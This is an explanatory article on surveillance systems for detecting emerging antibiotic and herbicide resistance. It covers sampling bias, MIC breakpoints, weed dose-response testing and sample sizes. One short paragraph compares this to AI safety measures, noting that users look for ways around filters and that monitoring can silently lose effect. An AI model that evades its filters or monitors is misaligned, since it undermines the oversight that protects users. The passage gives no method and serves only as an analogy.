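# Surveillance Systems for Detecting Emerging Resistance Early

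## Resistance and the purpose of watching for it

Resistance surveillance is the organised collection and testing of samples from patients or fields to find out whether a drug or herbicide still works against its target organisms. Resistance is a heritable ability to survive a dose that normally kills or stops the organism. Bacteria, weeds and parasites such as those that cause malaria have evolved it. The World Health Organization (WHO) pools national figures on bacterial resistance through its GLASS programme. Scientists test for resistance in weeds by collecting seed from fields and testing the plants that grow from it.

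Surveillance aims to detect resistance early, when a hospital can respond to a single resistant infection by isolating the patient. If the hospital finds out only when a third of its infections are resistant, it has to change what it prescribes to everybody, and there may be no other drug to use.

### How treatment selects for resistance

Even before a drug is used, a few organisms in a large population may carry a gene or a mutation that lets them survive it. Treatment kills most of the others, and the survivors reproduce and pass on the trait. Through this process, which biologists call selection, a larger share of the population is resistant at the next treatment.

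An invented example shows why resistance tends to go unnoticed. One weed in a thousand in a field is resistant, and a herbicide kills 95% of the susceptible plants and none of the resistant ones. Each spraying then multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible plants by 20, so about 2% of the surviving weeds are resistant after one spraying, 29% after two and 89% after three. Real fields change more slowly, because seed from earlier years lies dormant in the soil and dilutes each new generation, but the curve has the same shape. According to HRAC's *Monitoring & Mitigation*, a page by the herbicide industry's committee on resistance, people may not suspect resistance until 30–40% of the weeds are resistant. Before that, they may blame the weather or a poor spraying job for the surviving plants. The invented field is close to that level after two sprayings, and about one more would leave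 the herbicide nearly useless.

Penicillin is the standard bacterial example. Researchers described penicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* in 1944, within four years of the drug's first use against this bacterium, and resistance rates of 80% were common by about 1960 (Harkins, Pichon and colleagues, 2017, *Methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus emerged long before the introduction of methicillin*). Blackgrass is the most expensive European case among weeds. *Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass* (Kersten, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that two groups of herbicides have widely lost their effect on it, and cites an estimate of £0.4 billion a year in lost profit for England alone.

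Biologists had assumed that, before any spraying, a resistance mutation at a given position in the DNA occurs in something like one gene copy in a billion. *DNA Analysis of Herbarium Specimens of the Grass Weed Alopecurus myosuroides* (Délye, Deulvot and Chauvel, 2013) checked this on dried blackgrass plants from museum collections, all older than the herbicides in question. Of 685 specimens with usable DNA, one carried a known resistance mutation on one of its two copies of the gene, which is one copy in 1,370, or about 7 in 10,000. A single plant is weak evidence for a frequency (the 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 34 in 10,000), and botanists like to pick vigorous plants, which may have favoured this mutation. Even so, the low end of the interval is several orders of magnitude above one in a billion.

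Kersten and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by studying living plants. They sequenced one herbicide's target gene in blackgrass from fields across Europe, mostly fields where farmers already suspected resistance. They found at least two different resistant versions of the gene in 23 of the 27 populations with resistance mutations, and in one field they found ten that had arisen independently. This complicates surveillance because such a field has no single founding plant that an early search could have found and destroyed.

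### Two questions, two kinds of system

Surveillance usually aims either to measure how common a known resistance is or to detect a new one. Trend surveillance does the first by repeatedly measuring resistance prevalence, the share of tested isolates, plants or fields that are resistant. (An isolate is a strain of a microbe grown from one sample, usually from one patient.) An early warning system verifies and reports a new or very rare resistance as soon as a laboratory finds it.

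WHO separates routine surveillance from early warning. Its *Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS)* lists a module for routine national data, and its *GLASS-EAR* describes a separate one, launched in 2018, where experts share reports of new types of resistance and assess their importance. Many countries have only routine surveillance. Iera, Isonne and colleagues (2025), in *Availability and Key Characteristics of National Early Warning Systems*, searched for national systems that could detect, verify and report emerging resistance promptly. They counted resistance as emerging if it was new, very rare, or known elsewhere but newly found in an area. They excluded programmes that analysed their data only once a year or sent no alerts. Seven systems in 72 high-income countries qualified. The search relied on public documents in four languages and probably missed some,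 but routine surveillance is well established in rich countries, so the gap is specifically in early warning.

### The two-phase scheme for new antibiotics

A new antibiotic illustrates the difference between the two jobs, since ideally there is no trend to measure on the day it goes on sale. In *Surveillance of Resistance to New Antibiotics*, Morel, de Kraker and Harbarth (2021) asked ten experts how to monitor such a drug. They used a modified Delphi procedure, in which panel members answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers, and counted 70% agreement as consensus. They did the study because public systems tracked older drugs and left most of the monitoring of new ones to the companies that sold them, which owned the data and stood to lose sales if resistance appeared.

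The panel settled on two phases of surveillance. Early warning starts as soon as doctors in an area begin to use the drug, however little they use it. Every hospital sends any isolate it suspects is resistant to a reference laboratory, a specialised laboratory that confirms unusual results and has some obligation to report what it finds. The laboratory first reports counts of resistant samples and patients, then adds proportions soon after. Routine monitoring starts once resistance has begun to spread. It should cover as many institutions as possible and, ideally, collect every test result for the drug, including susceptible ones.

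The susceptible results matter because they form part of the denominator when calculating prevalence, and a skewed denominator distorts the estimate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 infections are resistant, so the true prevalence is 10%. If doctors mostly send samples after a treatment has failed, the laboratory might test 80 of the 100 resistant infections but only 180 of the 900 susceptible ones, and report a prevalence of 31% (80 out of 260). Morel and colleagues describe this bias and note that a plain count of resistant infections is too low, since in this example 20 went untested. The bias is serious for trend surveillance, because a change in doctors' habits could be mistaken for a change in the bacteria. But the same habit is close to ideal for early warning, because the first resistant case is most likely to be found among treatment failures.

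The same conflict between early warning and routine monitoring arises with repeat samples from one patient. For early warning, the reference laboratory should receive all of them so that it can follow how the strain evolves. In routine monitoring, they would count one sick person several times, so programmes often keep only the first isolate per patient per year, which may not be the most resistant one. As a compromise, the panel suggested keeping the most resistant isolate. The two purposes also differ in how quickly data must be reported. The experts wanted national authorities to clean and validate routine data before passing it on, but thought that laboratories might need to contact the surveillance body directly about a first case.

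Morel and colleagues asked the panel when a country should move from one phase to the other, using an imaginary drug, a "super-penem" for infections that resist almost everything else, and a scale of spread that runs from no cases to endemic. Eight of the ten placed the switch between the stage of unrelated outbreaks in separate hospitals and the next stage, linked outbreaks among hospitals that refer patients to each other. The two dissenters wanted it much earlier, after the first scattered cases. One argued that the drug was too important to wait, and the other had in mind countries where resistance to carbapenems, an older group of last-resort antibiotics, was already endemic. Their point seems right, at least in part. The fewer the alternatives to a drug, the less resistance it takes to make a situation dangerous, so no single stage can suit every drug.

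The scheme is the considered opinion of ten experts and has no track record. All ten worked in well-funded settings in Europe or North America. They expected tight budgets to limit regular reporting to selected hospitals, which Morel and colleagues concede risks missing the first resistant strains.

### Five dates

Whether a warning came in time depends on the dates of several events, which accounts of resistance often treat as one. The table lists five of these dates, and its right-hand column gives them for methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) in Britain, using the history that Harkins and colleagues reconstructed.

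| Date | What it marks | MRSA in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First resistant case | The earliest organism that anyone can show, or infer, to have been resistant | About 1946, inferred from the DNA of stored isolates |
| First detection | A test result first shows the resistance | October 1960 |
| Confirmation | A reference laboratory or a second test verifies the result | In effect the same date, since the national reference laboratory did the testing |
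| Publication | People outside the programme can read about it | 1961 |
| Response | Somebody changes treatment, hygiene or use because of it | Harkins and colleagues give no date, and describe infection control in hospitals at the time as limited |

Methicillin came into use in Britain in 1959 to treat penicillin-resistant infections, and the reference laboratory began screening for resistance to it almost immediately. Among more than 5,000 strains, it found three resistant isolates, all from one hospital. None of the people who carried them had received methicillin. This suggested that the drug had not produced the resistance, but the explanation took more than half a century. Harkins and colleagues sequenced 209 early isolates, many of them freeze-dried since the 1960s. Because mutations build up in a bacterial lineage at a roughly steady rate, they could use the differences among isolates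 of known date to estimate that the common ancestor lived in 1946, with a 95% interval from 1938 to 1952. Penicillin was coming into wide use then, and the gene that protects against methicillin also protects against penicillin. The 1946 estimate applies only to this lineage, and Larsen, Raisen and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of methicillin resistance predates the clinical use of antibiotics*, put the origin of methicillin resistance in general even earlier.

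The detection delay is the time between the first resistant case and its recognition by the surveillance system. Where resistance is older than the product, it makes more sense to measure the delay from the product's introduction. For MRSA, the delay is about 14 years from the first resistant case, but for most of that time there was no methicillin to test with. Measured from the drug's introduction, the delay was about a year. The herbarium blackgrass is a more extreme case. The resistant plant grew near Bordeaux in 1888, and the first herbicide of the relevant kind reached French farmers in 1978.

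The recorded date of the first case also depends on which samples a programme kept. Testing stored samples years later can reveal earlier cases that the programme missed, which makes its detection look slower. A programme that discards its samples may look faster because it can't discover the cases it missed.

First detection could mean the date a specimen was taken or the date a novel organism was identified in it. Here it means the date of the result, because nobody can act on the specimen before then. CDC, the US public health agency, warns in its containment guidelines that time often passes between the two, and advises retesting the patient if the gap exceeds a month.

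### What becomes harder as resistance spreads

Containment is the first option lost as resistance spreads, because each case takes so much work. When an organism is new to the country, CDC guidelines call for the hospital to isolate the patient and tell the health department within 24 hours. Investigators trace everywhere the patient received care over at least the previous 30 days and screen the people who shared a room or a ward. If they suspect that the organism is spreading, they survey the affected units about every two weeks, usually until two surveys in a row find no new cases. This is feasible for one patient and perhaps for twenty. CDC intends it only for the stages before an organism becomes endemic, meaning that facilities across a region regularly see locally acquired cases. After that, control depends on general prevention.

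Some of the evidence that early containment works comes from modelling. In *Modeling the Impact of Multi-Drug Resistant Organism (MDRO) Regional Containment Strategies*, Octaria, Paul and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier simulation, based on one northeastern US state, in which coordinated action across hospitals cut the prevalence of one group of carbapenem-resistant bacteria by 76%. They built their own model because nobody knew whether the result would hold in another state. Resistant weeds leave even less time for containment. The Herbicide Resistance Action Committee (HRAC) considers eradication generally infeasible once a resistant population exists, because its seed survives in the soil, and recommends slowing the spread instead.

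Once containment has failed, the remaining option is to change the treatment. Doctors often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has tested the patient's own infection, so they rely on the local prevalence of resistance, which is why tracking trends now matters more than raising an alarm. But every patient then gets the replacement, including the many whom the old drug would still have cured, and the replacement faces the same selection that made the old drug less effective. Resistance to the replacement may even exist already when it is introduced, as it did with methicillin.

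When a drug stops working, there may be no replacement. Morel and colleagues noted in 2021 that only one in four newly approved antibiotics belonged to a new class or worked in a new way, and that none of those acted against the Gram-negative bacteria that WHO ranks as critical threats. The CDC guidelines already cover organisms that no available drug can treat. Controlling these organisms mainly means preventing further infections, which depends on finding cases while they are few.

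Developers of AI systems have a related problem with the training, filters, monitoring, containment and testing meant to keep a system from causing harm. They check these safety measures against particular models and users, but new models behave differently from old ones, and some users keep looking for ways around a filter. A measure that worked at release can therefore lose its effect without anyone having altered it, and developers have sometimes found this out only from an incident.

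## Collecting samples and testing them for resistance

The source of a surveillance programme's samples determines which patients or fields its results describe, and the test it uses determines what counts as resistant. An unnoticed change in either can look like a change in resistance.

### Where the samples come from

Programmes can collect samples in four ways, and many combine them. They can sample where someone has reported a treatment failure, or use specimens that doctors already send to laboratories. They can also rely on sentinel sites, which are fixed clinics, laboratories or other locations that continually supply samples to represent a wider population. Or they can run a random survey, which selects places or patients by chance.

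| Design | What it can estimate | Cost | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | Whether resistance is present, and what share of failures it explains | Low, since farmers or doctors do the searching | Greatly overstates prevalence if anyone treats it as a prevalence figure |
| Routine specimens | Prevalence among the patients whom doctors choose to test | Low per sample, where good laboratories already exist | Usually overstates |
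| Sentinel sites | Change over time at those sites | Moderate but permanent, since each site needs trained staff and a reliable laboratory | Either direction, depending on the sites |
| Random survey | Prevalence in the population that the survey draws from | High | Small bias, but misses people who never reach a clinic, and easily misses rare resistance |

Treatment failures are the obvious place to look for new resistance. *Confirmation of Resistance to Herbicides and Evaluation of Resistance Levels* (2013), a review of test methods for weeds, cites advice to sample where herbicides have failed. It gives the example of a Kansas survey in which researchers drove outward from a known resistant field and took samples wherever they saw the same weed. Such samples can prove that resistant plants exist and show how many of the failures are due to resistance. But they leave out fields where spraying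 worked, so they can't show how common resistance is across all fields or which farming practices favour it.

Testing only the fields where herbicide failed doesn't show how common resistance is. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 fields. In the first, herbicide fails in 50 fields because the weeds are resistant and in another 50 because of bad weather or poor spraying. In the second, it fails in 300 fields for each reason. A laboratory that tests only the failures finds resistance in half of them in both counties, although the true prevalence is 5% in the first and 30% in the second. The figure of one half is still correct for the failed fields, and it is useful to a farmer who wants to know why the spray didn't work.

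Clinics run into the same problem. In the previous section's example, testing mostly treatment failures turned a true prevalence of 10% into 31%, and culturing only the failures distorts the figure further. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 infections are again resistant, and that the usual drug fails in 80% of the resistant infections and 10% of the susceptible ones. There are then 80 resistant failures and 90 susceptible ones, so the clinic reports 47% resistance. In general, if p is the true prevalence and f<sub>R</sub> and f<sub>S</sub> are the failure rates for resistant and susceptible infections, the clinic reports

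p × f<sub>R</sub> / (p × f<sub>R</sub> + (1 − p) × f<sub>S</sub>).

It could work backwards to p if it knew both failure rates, but to learn those it would have to test patients whose treatment succeeded. WHO's *GLASS manual for antimicrobial resistance surveillance in common bacteria causing human infection* (2023) warns of this overestimate wherever many patients are tested only after treatment has failed or when they are severely ill. The manual adds that testing patients already on antibiotics can distort the rate, probably because the drug has already killed the susceptible bacteria, so samples from those infections grow nothing in the laboratory and are left out of the denominator.

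Failure reports also tend to come late. An extension specialist cited in the herbicide review found that farmers in the southern United States generally report the problem after the third season of seeing more surviving weeds. By then a report may still be the first warning for the region, but it does little to help the field it came from.

WHO built GLASS mainly on routine specimens, the blood, urine and other samples that doctors send to a laboratory to diagnose a patient. Countries can record the results as isolate-based data, which cover only patients whose samples grew one of the bacteria under surveillance, or as sample-based data, which also cover patients whose samples grew something else or nothing. WHO prefers sample-based data because they help explain changes in the percentage of infections that are resistant. For example, a hospital might culture blood from 1,000 patients in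 each of two years, finding *E. coli* in 100 patients the first year, 20 of them with resistant strains, and in 60 the second year, 18 of them with resistant strains. Isolate-based data would show resistance rising from 20% to 30%. Sample-based data would also show that resistant infections fell slightly among the same number of patients tested, and that the percentage rose because susceptible infections fell from 80 to 42.

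The main weakness of routine specimens is that doctors decide whom to test. They test intensive-care and surgical patients more readily than others, and the hospitals that report are often large ones in main cities. Many patients with a simple urinary infection get a prescription without a test, which, according to WHO, makes resistance rates in urine samples too high. People who treat themselves with drugs from a pharmacy may never enter the data. If the drug cures them, the infections that do reach a hospital will be disproportionately resistant. Laboratories can add another bias by testing a second-line drug only on isolates that already resist the first-line one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 isolates resist the first drug, and that the second drug fails against 20 of those 200 and against 4 of the other 800. The laboratory tests only the 200, so it misses the 4 and reports 10% resistance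 to the second drug, when the true figure is 24 of 1,000, or 2.4%.

WHO attributes the bias to how people generalise from the data. Figures from city hospitals can be accurate for those hospitals, but a ministry makes an error when it uses them to write treatment guidelines for rural clinics.

Sentinel sites give a programme more control over this selection. In GLASS the two designs overlap, because countries collect routine specimens through chosen surveillance sites, starting with at least one and adding others as they can. A sentinel site usually selects patients in much the same way every year, so its biases partly cancel when analysts compare years, which makes the trend in resistance more trustworthy than the level. This advantage disappears if the set of sites changes. Suppose two city hospitals report 30% resistance, and four district hospitals with 10% resistance join them the next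 year. If each hospital supplies the same number of isolates, the national figure falls from 30% to about 17%, even though resistance hasn't changed at any hospital. WHO tells countries to allow for this when they interpret trends, and the simplest way is to compare only the sites that reported in both years.

Random surveys reduce selection bias but cost much more. In the national surveys that WHO now promotes alongside routine data, the organisers choose hospitals at random, including some without a microbiology laboratory. For up to about a year, staff look for every patient who meets a written definition of a suspected bloodstream infection, take blood from all of them, and send it to the nearest laboratory with reliable quality control. Doctors therefore don't decide whom to test. The work is demanding, and WHO warns that a survey can become invalid if staff depart from the protocol.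 Surveys also miss people who never reach a hospital, and one run every few years can't detect what happens in between.

For weeds, the equivalent is to choose fields at random and question the farmers about their practices. Some surveys mix the designs. Davis and colleagues, whose study of horseweed in Indiana features in *Confirmation of Resistance to Herbicides and Evaluation of Resistance Levels*, used mapping software and government crop data to pick fields in advance. Surveyors can then take extra samples between those points wherever they see weeds that have survived spraying. The random fields give the prevalence and the extra ones improve the chance of finding something rare, provided the analysts keep the two sets apart. (How many samples a survey needs for either purpose is a matter for the next section.)

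Even in a well-chosen field, sampling after spraying can give a misleading figure. In the hypothetical field from the previous section, 0.1% of the weeds were resistant before any herbicide was used, but 2% of the survivors were resistant after one spraying. Seed from those survivors would not represent the whole population. To find the frequency of resistance in that population, a researcher would have to take soil cores and count the living seed in them, which the herbicide review considers necessary for precise work but often impractical.

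### Testing microbes: the MIC and the lines drawn across it

To test a bacterium against a drug, a laboratory first grows it from the patient's sample, because the standard tests need living cells. It then adds the same number of cells to every well in a row, with each well containing twice the drug concentration of the one before, and leaves them overnight. The minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) is the lowest concentration that stops growth. For example, if an isolate grows in the wells with 0.5, 1 and 2 mg/L but not in those with 4 or 8 mg/L, its MIC is 4 mg/L. The true value lies between 2 and 4 mg/L, and a repeat test may well give a result one step higher or lower.

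In disk diffusion, a cheaper method, a technician places a paper disk soaked in the drug on a plate covered with bacteria and measures the clear zone around it. A wider zone means a more susceptible isolate. The two methods usually agree. Vanstokstraeten, Belasri and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of E. coli susceptibility for amoxicillin/clavulanic acid*, tested 237 isolates with both methods and got the same category for 90% of them. The disagreements went in both directions, and most of the isolates whose resistance was missed by disk diffusion were close to the dividing line.

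An MIC is a concentration, and doctors need a breakpoint to tell from it whether the drug will work. An isolate with an MIC above the breakpoint counts as resistant because treatment is likely to fail. EUCAST, the European committee that sets breakpoints, describes its procedure in *Harmonisation of breakpoints for existing antimicrobial agents* (2025). The committee considers the usual doses, how much of the drug reaches the blood and for how long, the MICs of the species, and any evidence on how patients fared at different MICs. Because a breakpoint depends on how doctors use the drug as well as on the bacterium, it can legitimately rise if they adopt a higher dose. National committees once weighed these factors differently, and by EUCAST's count Europe has used at least seven sets of breakpoints. Comparisons of resistance rates between countries were misleading until EUCAST harmonised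 the values for commonly used drugs in 2010.

The epidemiological cut-off is based only on the bacteria. If a laboratory plots the MICs of many isolates of one species on a logarithmic scale, those with no acquired resistance, called the wild type, form a bell-shaped hump. The cut-off is the upper edge of that hump. *En Route towards European Clinical Breakpoints for Veterinary Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing* gives a cut-off of 8 mg/L for amoxicillin and *E. coli*, with MICs ranging from 0.25 to 256 mg/L. EUCAST sets cut-offs partly by eye and partly with software. The software fits a curve to the wild-type hump and finds the values that include 97.5% and 99% of it, according to *Overview of Quantitative Methodologies to Understand Antimicrobial Resistance via Minimum Inhibitory Concentration*. An occasional isolate just above the cut-off is therefore expected even if the bacterial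 population has not changed.

Whether an MIC is above or below the cut-off doesn't establish whether treatment will work. Some species are poor targets for a given drug even without acquired resistance. ESCMID's *When there are no breakpoints* (2026), advice from the European society for clinical microbiology, covers drugs and species without breakpoints. It discourages doctors from using a drug against an isolate above the wild-type range and asks for further assessment before they use it against one within that range.

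An alert value is an MIC that a surveillance programme sets below the breakpoint to detect falling susceptibility sooner. It serves a similar purpose to the cut-off, but the programme chooses it for convenience and doesn't have to derive it from the distribution of MICs. US surveillance of gonorrhoea has relied on alert values.

The invented results below show what each threshold adds. They give the number of isolates at each MIC, out of 1,000 tested in each of two years. The epidemiological cut-off is 0.25 mg/L, the alert value is 1 mg/L (the programme counts isolates at or above it), and the breakpoint is 2 mg/L.

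| MIC (mg/L) | 0.06 or less | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 | 500 | 190 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 200 | 450 | 230 | 70 | 35 | 14 | 1 |

Measured by the breakpoint, resistance has risen only from 0 to 0.1%. Over the same period, the share at or above the alert value has risen from 0.4% to 5%, and the share above the cut-off from 1% to 12%. The first year's 1% might be just the tail of the normal hump, but that can't explain 12%. A programme that recorded only "susceptible" or "resistant" would have missed three years of warning.

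An alert value gives early warning only when resistance builds up in small steps. *The European Union summary report on antimicrobial resistance* for 2016 describes two patterns. Some bacteria become resistant gradually, for instance through changes that let less of the drug through the cell wall, and their MICs fill the gap between the normal population and the fully resistant one. Others acquire a gene for an enzyme that destroys the drug. Their MIC can jump from the normal range to far above the breakpoint in one step, which leaves two separate peaks in the MIC distribution with nothing between them. An alert value gives no lead time against this kind of resistance, so the programme has to detect the first resistant isolate itself.

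### Reading the genes

Genetic tests can identify the cause of resistance in an isolate's DNA. A targeted test copies one stretch of DNA and checks it for a known gene or mutation. Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of the isolate's DNA, and software compares it with a database of known resistance genes. An MIC doesn't identify the mechanism of resistance, so laboratories often run a genetic test after finding a high MIC. Sequences also show how closely isolates are related, which helps investigators decide whether a cluster of cases is one outbreak or a group of unrelated cases. Analysts can search old sequences again when researchers discover a new resistance gene.

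How well genes predict resistance depends on the drug. Vanstokstraeten and colleagues sequenced 233 of their *E. coli* isolates and searched for acquired beta-lactamase genes, which code for enzymes that destroy penicillin-type drugs. They found the genes in 83 of the 91 isolates that tested resistant to amoxicillin/clavulanic acid by the European method, but also in 44 of the 142 susceptible ones. Counting carriers would therefore have put resistance at about 55%, compared with 39% by culture test. Part of the reason is that clavulanic acid is added to block these enzymes and often does. Counting only the genes that defeat the combination would have predicted resistance better, but identifying those genes requires comparing genes with culture results.

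### Testing weeds: one dose or many

The classical test for weeds starts with seed from plants that survived spraying. Collectors must gather the seed after it ripens but before the crop is harvested, which may leave only a short window. The herbicide review suggests sampling 20 to 40 parent plants per field for species that mostly pollinate themselves. For species that cross-pollinate, 5 to 10 are enough, because each plant carries a mixture of the field's genes. Researchers break the seed's dormancy, raise seedlings in pots, spray them, and assess them one to four weeks later. The test takes one to two months, so farmers usually can't act on the result until the next season.

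Every run should include a population known to be susceptible, partly to show that the herbicide and the sprayer worked. This population is hard to choose. Plants next to the suspect field may have received resistance genes through pollen, or low doses of drifting spray may have selected them for tolerance. Plants from a distant region may differ for reasons unrelated to the herbicide.

For a large survey, researchers usually spray one discriminating dose, often the recommended field dose, which kills susceptible plants and spares resistant ones. Suppose they spray 100 seedlings from a suspect field and 100 from a susceptible population, and 62 of the suspect seedlings survive but only 2 of the susceptible ones. The 2 are probably escapes that got too little herbicide. If susceptible plants in the suspect group escaped at the same rate, about 61 of those 100 seedlings were resistant. That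 is ample proof of resistance, but the suspect seedlings' parents had survived herbicide in the field, so 61% is not the prevalence there.

Testing at a single dose doesn't show how strong the resistance is. For the first case in a species, the European Weed Research Society's *Criteria for Weed Resistance Population Validation* (2021) refers to an international standard that requires a full dose-response experiment. HRAC's *Criteria for Confirmation of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* calls for at least eight rates, including zero, and two or three susceptible populations from nearby. Heap asks contributors to *The International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database*, which lists confirmed cases, for the results of each herbicide test and the year, place and crop.

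Researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The usual one is

growth = c + (d − c) / (1 + (dose / GR<sub>50</sub>)<sup>b</sup>),

where d is growth without herbicide, c is growth at very high doses, b sets the steepness, and GR<sub>50</sub> is the dose that halves growth, measured between those two limits. The resistance index is the GR<sub>50</sub> of the suspect population divided by that of the susceptible one. The invented experiment below has a GR<sub>50</sub> of 50 grams per hectare for the susceptible plants and 400 for the suspect ones, and a steepness of 2 for both. Growth is a percentage of the unsprayed plants.

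| Dose (g/ha) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Suspect | 100 | 99.6 | 98 | 94 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 6 |

The index is 400 divided by 50, or 8, so a farmer would need eight times as much herbicide for the same effect. Because the two curves have the same shape, the ratio is 8 at every level of growth. Real curves often differ in steepness, and then the index depends on the level of growth at which the researcher measures it.

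Whether an index of 8 matters depends on the field dose. If the recommended dose is 200 g/ha, the suspect plants keep 80% of their growth and the herbicide has failed. If it is 1,600 g/ha, they keep 6% and the farmer may notice nothing. For this reason, HRAC's *Confirming Resistance* accepts a case only if the weed is a problem for the farmer at recommended rates. Even a small index can matter, as the herbicide review cites reports that European farmers complain when the index is about 2.

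The choice of susceptible population also changes the index. If the researchers had picked one with a GR<sub>50</sub> of 25, the same suspect plants would have scored 16. A rise in the index between studies may therefore only mean that the comparison plants were different. Badly spaced doses can also make the estimate imprecise. *Confirmation of Resistance to Herbicides and Evaluation of Resistance Levels* shows a case where the estimated index was 8 but the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 14.6, which includes 1, the value for no difference. For a greenhouse with room for 24 units, the paper recommends 8 doses with three repeats each or 12 doses with two, rather than 6 doses with four.

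The practical and biological measures of resistance in weeds are roughly like those in microbes. Survival at the field dose, like the breakpoint, shows whether treatment still works. The resistance index, like the epidemiological cut-off, can show that a population is becoming harder to kill while the recommended dose still controls it. Biological measures therefore give earlier warning, but a sceptical farmer has some reason to ignore them while the spray still works.

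Faster tests can give a result within the season, in time for the farmer to change the next spraying. One method, which detects any kind of resistance, puts young seedlings on a gel containing the herbicide and checks for new roots and leaves after 10 to 14 days. Tests on small disks cut from leaves take a day or two, but they easily miss resistance unless the tissue is young and healthy. DNA tests can give a result within a day, and a laboratory can run hundreds of them. One such test could detect a single resistant plant in a pooled sample of 1,000, which no greenhouse test could do as cheaply.

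### How the measurement goes wrong

In the table of MICs above, lowering the breakpoint from 2 to 0.5 mg/L would raise reported resistance in year 4 from 0.1% to 5% for the same isolates and MICs. Such revisions are common and usually supported by good clinical evidence. *Breakpoint drift* (Sallam, 2025), an opinion article, compares the US criteria for 2015 and 2025. For the group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, a clear zone of 21 mm around a ciprofloxacin disk counted as susceptible in 2015 but as resistant by 2025. If a hospital plots both periods on one graph, part of any rise in resistance is due to the new criteria.

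A Brussels hospital suspected that a change in testing standards had contributed to an apparent rise in resistance. More than 90% of its *E. coli* blood isolates tested susceptible to amoxicillin/clavulanic acid between 1997 and 2005, but only 57% did by 2018. In 2014 the hospital had switched from the American standard to the European one, which changed both the breakpoint and the test itself. The American method keeps clavulanic acid at half the amoxicillin concentration, while the European method fixes it at 2 mg/L. Vanstokstraeten and colleagues tested frozen isolates from 1985 to 2018 by both methods. The European method classed 61% as susceptible and the American method about 75%. Within each method, susceptibility differed little before and after the switch: 63% and 58% by the European method, and 75% and 74% by the American.

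Much of the apparent collapse in susceptibility therefore came from the change in laboratory method, but the study doesn't prove that resistance stayed constant. The test for a trend was close to statistical significance (P = 0.069), and the sample was small, with only 11 isolates from 1985. The change in method also doesn't explain the whole drop. Even by the American method, only 75% of the isolates up to 2010 were susceptible on retesting, compared with the 90% that the hospital had reported around 2000. The hospital's routine tests may have missed some resistance in those years.

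Sallam proposes that every report state which breakpoint version it used, and that laboratories retest any old isolates they still have. Recording the MIC itself also helps, because analysts can then apply any breakpoint to old results. Epidemiological cut-offs avoid part of the problem. *The European Union Summary Report on Antimicrobial Resistance* for 2019–2020 notes that a change of dose can move a clinical breakpoint but not a cut-off, and Vivli's project description *Missing the (break)point?* reports that EUCAST encourages using cut-offs in surveillance for similar reasons. But a cut-off is valid only for a defined test method. The hospital in Brussels needed the frozen bacteria because its method had changed, and neither old MICs nor a fixed cut-off would have settled the matter.

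Genetic tests have a different weakness. They find only what their designers already knew about. The DNA tests in the herbicide review looked for changes in the protein that a herbicide attacks, so they missed plants that survive by breaking the herbicide down. Eight of the resistant isolates in Brussels had no acquired beta-lactamase gene, and Vanstokstraeten and colleagues suggest that changes in the bacteria's own genes may explain their resistance.

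A DNA test that covers only some resistance mechanisms can miss a trend as well as a few cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants are resistant, 70 through a known mutation and 30 through faster breakdown of the herbicide. Five years later, 150 of 1,000 are resistant, 50 through the mutation and 100 through faster breakdown. A survey that relied on a DNA test for the mutation would report a fall from 7% to 5%, although resistance had risen from 10% to 15%. Surveys can check for this by spraying or culturing some of the samples that the genetic test classed as susceptible. If many of them survive, the test does not cover one of the mechanisms.

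The last problem comes from newer diagnostic tests, many of which identify an infection from the microbe's DNA or proteins in the patient's sample, without growing anything. Patients get an answer sooner, often within hours, but the laboratory has no living isolate, so it can't measure an MIC or freeze the microbe for later. These tests give no information about resistance unless they also look for resistance genes, and those that do have the blind spot just described.

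Doctors may still order cultures mainly when treatment fails, which biases the sample toward resistant infections. If the hypothetical clinic with 10% resistance switches from culturing all its patients to culturing only those whose treatment failed, its reported resistance rises to 47%, even though the bacteria haven't changed. A programme can prevent this by paying for cultures from a fixed share of ordinary patients, chosen before their treatment outcomes are known. Because these cultures serve surveillance more than the patient, the surveillance budget has to cover them.

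## Sample size and the delay before detection

The number of cultures from ordinary patients that a programme should pay for depends on the lowest prevalence of resistance it hopes to detect. Because resistance keeps spreading during the search, this number also affects how long the first detection takes.

### Samples needed to find one case

Suppose that a share p of infections is resistant, and that a laboratory picks n infections at random and tests them. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being susceptible, so the chance that all n are susceptible is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of at least one resistant find, this must come down to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

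n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole sample. The laboratory needs 59 samples if the prevalence is 5%, 299 if it is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. For small p the formula is close to 3/p, so a resistance that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many samples. Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, apply the same formula to new variants of the coronavirus.

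The formula also gives the highest prevalence that a sample with no resistant isolates can't rule out. Many hospitals publish an antibiogram, a table of the share of each species that is susceptible to each drug. *Reporting of cumulative antimicrobial susceptibility testing data, including antibiograms* cites the usual advice to base each figure on at least 30 isolates. If all 30 are susceptible, the true prevalence of resistance could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. European monitoring of farm animals has traditionally aimed for 170 isolates per animal population, a sample that would miss resistance at 1% prevalence nearly one time in five. *Monitoring antimicrobial resistance trends in commensal Escherichia coli from livestock*, a Dutch study with 300 isolates a year, suggests that 170 may be too few to track rare resistance, though it didn't test the smaller number.

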